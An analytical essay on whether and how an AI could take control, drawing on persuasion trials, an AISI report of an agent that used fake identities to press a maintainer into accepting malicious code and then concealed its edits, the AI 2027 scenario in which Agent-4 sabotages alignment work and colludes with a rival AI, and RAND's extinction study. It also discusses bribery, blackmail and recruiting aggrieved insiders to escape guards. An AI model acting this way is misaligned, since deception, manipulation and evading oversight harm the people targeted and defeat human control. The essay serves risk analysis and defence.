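*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, even though they chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

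| Persuader | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary people who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

No individual human did better than the AI's average. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

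The AI lost its lead when it was slowed to human speed, which suggests that it had won mostly by supplying more claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when slowed, rather than through a deeper understanding of people. The participants were also poor at telling which claims were false. A superintelligence might find better arguments as well as more of them, but the trial gives little evidence that current models do.

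### Whether persuasion grows with capability

So far, persuasiveness has grown slowly with capability. Each tenfold increase in computing added 1.6 points, and at that rate, doubling an effect of 12 points would take about 35 million times as much computing. The trend was clear only among models that the researchers had given the same final training, and size made no reliable difference among models that companies had finished training in their own ways.

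In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people and found signs of faster progress in AI persuasion. In their first experiment, conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study with an older model had found no clear difference between AI and campaign advertisements. But the most capable models were not always the most persuasive. Grok 4 was generally the weakest persuader, although its developer, xAI, had reported that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge.

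These results show neither a plateau in persuasiveness nor the steep rise that would let an AI talk anyone into anything. New training methods could still produce jumps like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. Nobody knows where those limits are, and a superintelligence could be further from today's models than they are from the debaters.

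### From an opinion to an act

Changing an answer on a survey requires no sacrifice, but an AI trying to take over would need people to do things, some of them illegal or dangerous. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a conversation with AI made participants 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address.

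The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it added the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

In the trial with debaters and canvassers, AI also raised more for charity than the professional canvassers did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

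Giving an email address or 21 pence is a much smaller commitment than handing over a password or joining a fight. A guard who lets an AI out could lose a job or go to prison, and has been told in advance to refuse. The petition results suggest that an AI would do better to look for people who already want what it offers than to convert its guards. Cortés found allies among the Aztecs' enemies, and an AI might similarly find them among people who have a grievance against their employer or government, or who believe that AI deserves freedom.

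Small average effects can still matter when an act is rare. Suppose that willingness to break a serious rule follows a bell curve, and only people at least four standard deviations above the average would do it. That is about 32 people in a million. If an AI talked to a million people and moved everyone up by half a standard deviation, the number would rise to about 233, giving the AI about seven times as many accomplices. This calculation assumes that willingness to break rules shifts as easily as an opinion about farming or taxes, which no trial has tested.

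### Time, second opinions and warnings

Trust usually takes time to build, but in the trials strangers talked only once, for about ten minutes. Most of the effect wore off. A shift of 12.9 points after conversations with AI about politics had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. If an AI needed someone's help for a year, it would have to keep talking to that person, keep its promises and avoid being caught in a lie.

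Repeated contact could also make an AI more persuasive. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and they may come to trust an assistant that has given them good advice for two years. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. A trusted AI may hardly need to persuade anyone, because people willingly hand power to useful systems.

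People also check with one another. An employee who gets a strange request can ask a colleague, and a bank can call a customer back on a known number. Many organisations require two people to approve a large payment or a dangerous operation, so that one person's mistake is not enough to let it through. The trials did not measure the effect of these checks, because each participant faced the persuader alone. An AI that controlled a company's email and telephones could fake some of the second opinions, but it could not easily fake a conversation in person.

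Warnings only partly protect people from persuasion by AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first read that it was biased against their party. The strongest warning made them argue back more and reduced the change in their beliefs by 28%. However, ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, and nobody had told participants that it was hostile to them. A guard who knew that an AI was trying to escape would have a much stronger reason to distrust everything it wrote.

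### A few well-placed people

An AI doesn't have to persuade the public, or even most of its guards. Yudkowsky notes in his rules for the AI-box game that if security were lax enough, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. An AI could approach many people at once, study each of them and offer money. Someone who takes a bribe doesn't have to believe anything the AI says, and may think they are dealing with a foreign company or a criminal.

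An AI is much more likely to succeed if it needs any one of many people to agree than if it needs two particular people. If each person has a 5% chance of agreeing and decides independently, the chance that at least one of a hundred people agrees is 99.4%, while the chance that two particular people both agree is 0.25%. Defenders can therefore gain more from limiting what any one person can give away than from training everyone to resist persuasion.

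Approaching many people also increases the risk of exposure. If each of the hundred people has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 38,000. One report might achieve little, but several similar ones from people with access to the same system would be harder to dismiss. The AI could make each approach look different, but it would have to guess which people talk to each other.

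Trials have found little clear benefit from tailoring messages to the individual. Personal information added less than half a point in the largest trial, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But these experiments used facts such as age, party and existing opinions. An AI that had read someone's private messages might know about a debt, an affair or a sick child, and could use it for blackmail or a well-aimed offer. No ethical trial could measure how well this works. Human blackmailers and recruiters of spies have succeeded this way often enough that an AI would not need superhuman eloquence to do the same.

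### The software maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI put this kind of pressure on a real person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could hack. It had given them internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 actions.

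In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, apparently to solve its test. The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who decide which changes to accept. It then proposed the change and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. According to the discussion under Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, one agent tailored a message to a Danish-speaking maintainer by signing off in Danish.

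The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public was suspicious of the malicious code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic about three days after the activity began and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Mythos 5 did not solve its challenge in any of the runs in which it misbehaved, and AISI found no resulting harm.

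AISI is not sure how far the agent understood that its targets were real. The result matters more than the agent's beliefs for judging what an AI can achieve, and the agent failed against a person who had no special warning. Maintainers do expect bad code from strangers, though, and review is part of their work. An office worker who gets a routine request from several apparent colleagues may be less careful.

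AISI also warns that the margin was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The agent had only a few days and no reputation. A more patient agent could contribute useful code under one name for a year before proposing anything harmful, and could do so in hundreds of projects. At least one tired maintainer would probably approve the harmful change, but everyone else who read the code would also have to miss the harm.

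## The robot economy in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the "race" ending, two governments that fear each other give the AI money, land and workers. It hardly needs to ask for them, unlike the agent that, as a stranger, failed to win a favour from a software maintainer. The AI takes over openly only in 2030, when robots can do everything it once needed people for.

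### How the race ending unfolds

In autumn 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to it, for example, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them. The evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's.

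| Period | What the AI gains | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | The trust of senior officials, who consult it for hours a day | Data centres, access and permission |
| 2028 | Control of OpenBrain's computers and a large role in the military | Trillions of dollars, special economic zones with few regulations, and workers who build factories to its instructions |
| End of 2028 | A million new robots a month | Existing factories, parts and raw materials |
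| 2029 | A treaty that replaces the American and Chinese AIs with one shared successor | More zones around the world |
| Early 2030 | Industry that fills the zones and large parts of the ocean | Permission to expand into areas where people live |
| Mid-2030 | Everything else | Nothing, since the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately don't assume that an AI can talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, and they think the story would still make sense if it lobbied only as well as a typical corporate lobbyist. The persuasion trials therefore do little to refute the scenario. It depends on officials continuing to say yes to the AI for more than two years, which they do because its advice is excellent, China frightens them and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

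Investors and governments give Agent-5 an industry and human workers, who follow its instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Agent-5 never has to build an industry from a server with an internet connection, so the scenario, like the story of Sable, supports only the weaker claim that intelligence is enough when people also provide resources.

People also lose control well before the robots arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Yet Agent-5 decides against a coup then because people could probably still "pull the plug". People could physically stop it for a year or more afterwards, but the institutions that would have to give the order already rely on its advice. The robots later make it possible for the AI to act without people. In *Introducing AI 2027* on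 Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander explains that a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030 because it would by then have automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

### Ten doublings

If a stock of robots doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Going from one million robots to one billion takes ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. Ten doublings take ten years if the doubling time is one year, five years if it is six months, and ten months if it is one month. The starting number matters much less, since an AI that began with ten million robots instead of one million would need only 3.3 fewer doublings.

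*AI 2027* gives a doubling time of about a year for a fully autonomous robot economy, and a shorter one while it can still trade with people. The human economy doubles roughly every twenty years, though the fastest-growing countries have sometimes doubled theirs in under ten. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and populations of some plants and insects double in weeks.

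The car factory is a less helpful comparison than it looks. Most of a car's parts arrive from other factories, and a tonne of cars cannot do the work of a tonne of machine tools. For a robot economy to double, its suppliers have to double too, or have capacity to spare:

- Mines often take more than ten years to open, though exploration and permits account for much of that.
- Energy has to come from somewhere. A solar panel needs very roughly a year to generate the energy that went into making it, so an economy that ran on such panels alone, and used all their output to make more, could double no faster than about every eight months.
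- Chip plants take years to build, and a single chip spends about three months in production.
- Transport by sea from China to the United States takes about three weeks.
- Construction of a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries.
- Permits can add years, but governments can waive them, as they do in the scenario.

Delays like these hold back growth even if the factories themselves are extremely productive. Suppose that each factory can produce enough equipment for r new factories a year, and that each new one takes L years to start working. Output then grows at a rate g that satisfies g = r × e^(−gL), and the doubling time is about 0.69/g. With invented values for r and L, the doubling times are:

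| New factories per factory per year | No delay | Delay of 9 months | Delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| 20 | under 2 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |

With a nine-month delay, making the factories ten times as productive only cuts the doubling time to about a third of what it was. A superintelligence that wanted fast growth would have to shorten construction. Robots might help a lot, because construction still uses so much manual labour. *Where Has Construction Automation Been Successful?* (Potter, 2026) puts direct labour at close to 50% of the cost of building a new American house, compared with 6% to 8% of the cost of manufacturing a car. But inventors have been trying to automate building work since at least 1853, when one proposed a plastering machine, and the work is still labour-intensive.

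### Forethought's industrial explosion

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they basically agree with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, about how fast such an economy could grow. Forethought's researchers use the term "industrial explosion" for growth that speeds up because robots and factories build more and better robots and factories. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide this process into three phases.

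In the first phase, AI directs human workers. Forethought estimated in 2025 that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. In the second phase, robots replace the workers, and the system can copy itself about once a year with roughly today's physical technology. The third phase relies on molecular manufacturing, with doubling times of days or weeks, but there are doubts about whether anyone can build the machines it requires. Most of the race ending takes place in the first two phases.

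Davidson and MacAskill also think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software, even though software is much faster to copy. A factory that builds a second factory has doubled its output even if nobody has a new idea, whereas better software requires new ideas, which may become harder to find.

The physicist Damon Binder reached a similar figure for the second phase by another method, which he explained in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour cost nothing. He got a doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

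A cruder calculation suggests why the answer is not absurd. Suppose an economy's machines and buildings are worth three years of its output. If it put all its output into more machines and buildings, it would double in about two years. If the machines also ran day and night and so produced twice as much, it would double in about one year. Today's economies grow far more slowly, mainly because people consume most of what they produce and new machines are of little use without more workers to run them.

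This calculation shows what existing technology would allow if every industry expanded in step and the robots could do every job, but it can't show that anyone would arrange this. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same criticism, that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

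Growth might also speed up with experience, because manufacturers usually find cheaper and faster methods as they make more of a product. A superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each robot it built. It would then need only a tenth as many robots to reach any given doubling time, so each improvement would come a few doublings earlier, but the delays in construction would remain.

### Robot production today

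Binder argues in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. If that is right, such an AI would overcome robots' clumsiness, and the constraint would become the number of robots, which is still small. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière call this trend anomalous because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robotic arms, a mature industry that makes about 570,000 a year, takes around eight years to double.

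At the end of 2028 in the scenario, the special economic zones produce a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. If all were humanoids, humanoid production would have to grow 750-fold from its 2025 level. Even if it kept doubling every six months, it would reach only about two million a year by then. The comparison is imperfect because *AI 2027* does not specify the kind of robot. Manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, but most are vacuum cleaners, which would be of little use for building a chip plant.

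Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027 and funding were unlimited. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. AI 2027 reaches a rate near the top of their range two years earlier.

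Precision reducers, the sets of gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, would run short first. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output of some types would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Making reducers requires far less exacting conditions than making chips, however, and the report considers a 10- to 30-fold increase in output plausible if demand surged. Producing ten million humanoids a year would also require about 20 very large factories, with about 40,000 people to build them and up to 120,000 to run them. A government that wanted the robots badly enough could find that many workers.

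Wartime production shows how fast such a government can expand industry. In the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, a doubling time of about eight months. But the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge public funding. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. Their forecast is therefore too slow for a world with a superintelligence in charge, though nobody knows by how much.

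The scenario also needs fewer robots than one might expect. If production reaches 12 million a year at the end of 2028 and then doubles every eight to twelve months, the AI has very roughly 50 million robots when it attacks in mid-2030. That number is hard to reconcile with industry covering large parts of the ocean. But a robot that works around the clock might do the work of four people, so 50 million could replace 200 million workers, more than the whole American labour force. Much of today's work consists of feeding, housing, teaching and treating people, which would be unnecessary once the AI had killed everyone. The robots would still have to run and repair mines, power stations and chip plants, and 50 million might be enough for that.

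### Whether the physical world would keep up

Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, made *AI 2027* the main target of a November 2026 critique, *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh (2026) complains that such stories spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. Kaveh thinks they treat the physical world like a computer to hack, and argues that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time and that people would detect the preparations for a worldwide attack.

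The difficulty of moving the material depends on how much the AI has to build. A humanoid weighs about 60 kilograms, so a billion of them would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3% of the weight of steel the world makes in a year. The industry supporting them would weigh far more. Rich countries have roughly ten tonnes of steel in use per person, and if each robot needed that much, a billion robots would require about five years of the world's present steel output. Kaveh's objection is therefore strong against a machine civilisation by 2030 but much weaker against one by 2040, particularly if steel production also grows.

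The objection about detection fits a covert plan like Sable's better than this one. The zones and robot factories are public projects that governments boast about. People would certainly see the preparations, but in the story they ordered and paid for them. Only the biological weapons and the AI's real aims have to stay secret, and by 2030 the AI has long since subverted the systems meant to monitor it. Kaveh is right that the scenario barely explains the killing. But as with Sable, the AI has effectively taken over by then, so this gap weakens the case for extinction more than the case for takeover.

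The engineer George Hotz, whose company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, made a related complaint about a later scenario from the same group. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he describes suppliers who send the wrong part, products that fail at random after twenty minutes, and chips that warp in the oven. He thinks such problems are manageable, but that slow people usually aren't the cause of the delay, since a boat from China takes three weeks no matter who planned the shipment.

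Hotz's examples include two kinds of delay. Shipping and chip production take a fixed time, which a growing industry can plan around. If they add four months to the nine-month delay in the earlier calculation, the doubling time rises from about nine months to ten. Faults in a new design are less predictable because they can require many rounds of testing, and *AI 2027* describes an AI designing factories that are generations ahead of existing ones. The AI could expand its industry more reliably by copying machines that already work, but it would lose some of the advantage of its intelligence.

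In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that economic growth depends on politics and on making real objects, which takes repeated trial and error, and that a lack of intelligence is not what holds it back. Engineers already know how to build a good municipal water system, but poor cities go without one because residents don't want to pay more, unions fear for jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and in some places armed gangs profit from selling water. Fukuyama argues that a superintelligent machine might understand all this and still be unable to change it.

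Fukuyama is probably right about peacetime, but in the scenario the growth happens during an arms race. Red tape disappears because generals believe that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and very high salaries attract displaced workers. Governments overrode similar obstacles in the Second World War, when they converted car factories to make tanks and planes. Fukuyama's argument does suggest that a country without such a threat would let its AI build much less, so the robot economy depends heavily on fear of a rival.

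Kokotajlo and colleagues' best reply on speed is that the AI would begin by converting existing factories instead of building new ones. According to Denain and Rivière, Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a three-million-square-foot plant in Kentucky to make electric vehicles, so the first conversions could realistically be quick. By the time the robot economy outgrew what people could supply, it would already have made the mining equipment and solar panels it needed to supply itself. The reply is less convincing for chips, since few existing factories could switch to making them.

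### What the November 2026 forecast changes

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level reached five months later in the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

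The update's unanimous forecast is now that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The analysis was written quickly, but the update says any errors are very unlikely to overturn its main conclusions.

These forecasts concern work that people do at computers. Alexander had treated industry separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, distinguishing bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. AI that speeds up AI research relieves the first kind, but it doesn't make concrete set faster. A plant that takes nine months to build will take nine months whether superintelligence arrives in 2027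 or 2029. Better AI could eventually shorten industrial steps through better designs and planning, but only after those designs are built.

If faster software progress produced a superintelligence sooner, it would also find fewer robots. Denain and Rivière expect manufacturers to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027, so an AI that arrived then might find a few hundred thousand in the world. It would depend on human workers for longer than one that arrived in 2032 and found millions of robots already in use.

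The AI might not wait for robots, however. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. No robot economy could exist by then. An AI that took over that soon would have to act through computers and institutions, and it would have to keep people alive to run the power stations and factories. Those people could still stop working.

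### Stopping the build-out midway

For years after the robot economy began, people could interrupt it by cutting off its electricity, stopping deliveries of parts or refusing to work in its factories. Large factories and power stations are also hard to hide and easy to attack. But people who wait until the robots are numerous will act too late. If the number grows at a steady rate from a million to a billion in ten years, it reaches only 32 million after five, about 3% of the final total. At 125 million, it is only three doublings, or about three years, from a billion.

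Competition between states makes stopping harder. If two rivals of equal size both double their robot economies every year, a six-month pause by one leaves it about 30% smaller than the other. If they double every month, the same pause leaves it with a sixty-fourth of its rival's industry. A pause therefore sets a country back much less early on, when growth is slower and the evidence of danger is weakest. Binder also regards restraint as unstable, because physical output matters for military power and any country that holds back will fall behind.

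If the leading country started with a quarter of the world's output and doubled it every year, while everyone else's doubled every twenty years, it would produce more than the rest of the world combined in about 20 months. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a country could gain a decisive advantage this way, and whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial race. China builds factories faster than the United States, so this is a realistic worry for American leaders. They might respond by waiving even more of the rules that would let people inspect what the AI was building.

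Rivalry also gives each side a reason to stop the other. Alexander suggests that China might consider attacking American data centres if it saw it was about to lose, and that this danger could push both governments towards a deal. In the race ending, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, partly because his experts have frightened him about misalignment, but the American president refuses because he believes he is winning.

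Two years later the governments do sign an agreement, but their AIs have designed it. DeepCent's AI had detected early on that Agent-5 was misaligned, and had made a deal with it at people's expense. The treaty replaces both with a shared successor, and international monitors check that the American chips now run the new model, but they have no way to check its goals. Monitors could much more easily count robot factories, or confirm that human crews still ran the mines and power stations. A treaty that limited the factories and required the crews would keep the AI dependent on people even if everyone had misjudged its goals, but both governments would have to accept slower growth while they still thought they could win.

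## RAND's study of how AI could cause human extinction

AI 2027 and the story of Sable both end with nearly everyone dead, but they describe the killing only briefly. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined that step in detail in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

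### Working back from extinction

Studies like RAND's are rare. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that people who discuss a sudden loss of control usually focus on preventing or aligning a superintelligence, and seldom describe concrete scenarios. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests that extinction scenarios are scarce because they involve too many unknowns to make a clear story, and because there may be few ways extinction could happen.

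Vermeer described the project in the Scientific American essay *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The researchers worked out what an AI would have to do to kill every human being through nuclear war, disease or climate change, rather than cause a collapse of civilisation that left survivors.

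One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but failing to find one would not prove it, because an AI might use a method that nobody at RAND considered. The study is more informative about an obstacle that any method would face, however clever the weapon. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. People would also have to either not learn about the threat or not respond to it in time.

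### The three scenarios

The team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in its decisions, an AI could deceive the people who decide, or an AI could gain control of nuclear weapons systems without permission. The team found that none of these would plausibly lead to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer argues, there would be too few to target everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and a nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. Such a war would also be a strange choice for an AI trying to rule, because cities, power stations and data centres are more likely targets than remote villages, and the AI might lose more of what it depended on than people would.

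The researchers could not determine whether a pandemic was likely to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves once they knew that the disease threatened the species. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Reducing 8.2 billion people to fewer than 4,000 means killing all but about one in two million. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because they would be those who lived furthest away or hid best. An AI would therefore have to go on acting after the pandemic, when few people were left to keep its machines running.

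The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate heating of the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. The stronger gases might leave them nowhere to go. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) reports that the team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. The main obstacle is secrecy, because an AI would have to direct chemical production on a very large scale while hiding its purpose, its factories and the effects of the gases from everyone who monitors the atmosphere.

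The scenarios suggest a trade-off between speed and reach. Nuclear weapons act within hours but miss most of the inhabited world. Heating the planet would eventually affect everyone, but slowly enough for people to notice and shut down the factories. A disease falls somewhere in between, and people can respond by keeping apart. To kill everyone, an AI needs a method that reaches even the last survivors before people can stop it, or some other way to prevent them from responding.

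The RAND researchers acknowledge that a capable attacker would realistically use several methods together, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next, including natural ones. A population large enough in theory to recover might therefore still die out. This makes dispersal less reassuring than the separate scenarios suggest, because each assumes that survivors face only one catastrophe.

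Vermeer concludes that exterminating humanity would be very hard, though not completely impossible, but he doesn't give a probability. He mentions that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but says his team doubted that such predictions were much use for policy.

### What an AI would need besides intelligence

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

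- **The aim of causing extinction.** A system can be brilliant without wanting this, so a gain in intelligence does not supply it.
- **Access to critical physical systems**, such as weapons or chemical plants. People decide what to connect to a network and whom to authorise. An intelligent AI might get in without permission, but the systems have to exist and there has to be a way in.
- **The ability to survive without human maintainers.** This requires machines that can repair power lines, replace chips and mine raw materials.
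- **The ability to persuade or deceive people**, so that they help the AI and do not notice what it is doing until it is too late. Intelligence helps with this, but the outcome also depends on who is watching and whether they compare notes.

The third requirement is the most demanding, because an AI would still need the power grid and chip plants that people now run. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that much of the expertise needed to run them is local and has been hard for other organisations to copy. An AI might work out how to do all these jobs, but it could not be confident of succeeding until it had tested the whole supply chain. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce its risk of failure but not remove it, since most people have capable hands and still could not run a chip plant.

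This argument assumes that the AI cares about continuing to exist. An AI that wanted only to kill everyone could stop working once everyone's death was certain. In the geoengineering scenario, that point could come long before the last person died, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The AI would have a stronger need to keep working in the disease scenario, where it would have to deal with isolated survivors.

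An AI that already controlled the world's industry might not have to meet the first requirement, an intent to cause extinction. If it pursued some other goal and didn't care who died, it might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, as Sable's reactors do when they boil the oceans. Vermeer writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which is reasonable as long as people can still object to what is going on.

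### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about risks of human extinction, rejected the study's conclusion a month after it appeared. It saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of attack, and had little confidence in the researchers' ability to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than they were. It also complained that the RAND team said an AI would need capable robots in the disease scenario, when it could hire people instead. That complaint is only partly fair, because the team accepted human help as an alternative to robots. Hired people would also be less useful in the later stages, because the disease would be killing them too.

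Its main objection is that the study starts with extinction, although those who seize power rarely do it by killing all their subjects. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The Observatory calculates that killing about 0.01% of the population was enough. An AI could likewise show sufficient strength, win control and decide people's fate later, by any method and over any length of time.

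The example shows that a conqueror may need to kill few people, but it also needs a way to enforce its orders. The bombing worked because Germany had already invaded and could bomb another city the next day. Its soldiers then occupied the country. The Dutch government had escaped to London and stayed in the war, and the occupation ended after five years. An AI that threatened a country would need a comparable means of enforcement, and if it wanted to take its time deciding what to do with people, it would have to hold power far longer than Germany did.

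Even so, the reply exposes a limit of the study. Most of the obstacles the RAND team identified exist because people are free to respond. Communities can isolate themselves, inspectors can find the factories, and engineers can cut off the power. An AI that already governed could forbid or prevent all of this. It could also meet the third requirement without hurrying, by openly building up its robots until it no longer needed human maintainers. Control would make every requirement easier to meet except the aim of causing extinction, though indifference might then be enough.

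The chance that an AI takes control affects both the total risk of extinction and which route accounts for most of it. An AI could cause extinction after taking control, or directly, without taking control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 10% chance of taking control, a 30% chance of causing extinction if it does, and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone if it does not. The total risk is about 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes through control. If the RAND team had proved the direct route impossible, the total would fall only to 3%. But if the chance of taking control were 0.1% instead of 10%, the total would be about 0.13%, and most of it would come from the direct route.

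The study asked whether an AI could use particular means to kill everyone in a world that people still run, and the reply does not refute its answer to that question. But the reply does show that "very hard" can't be read as an estimate of the whole risk. The Observatory says that taking control is a lot easier than killing everyone directly, but it largely assumes this. Taking control could be easier and still be very hard, and the Observatory's examples are of human powers that already had armies.

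### Why extinction and control differ in difficulty

Evidence about extinction cannot stand in for evidence about control, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and the two make different demands on an AI:

| | To kill everyone | To control the world |
|---|---|---|
| Remote communities | The AI must reach all of them | It can ignore most of them |
| Human workers | It must be able to replace them if it is to survive | It can keep them working |
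| Human obedience | Unnecessary after the last step | Necessary for as long as the AI depends on people |
| Resistance | Ends with the last death | May return at any time |
| Warning | Mass deaths alert the survivors | Each transfer of power may look reasonable |

The RAND study's finding in the first row is the least relevant to takeover. A few thousand people on remote islands could save the species, but they could not stop an AI that ran the world's governments, factories and armies. Dispersal may even make it harder for people to organise.

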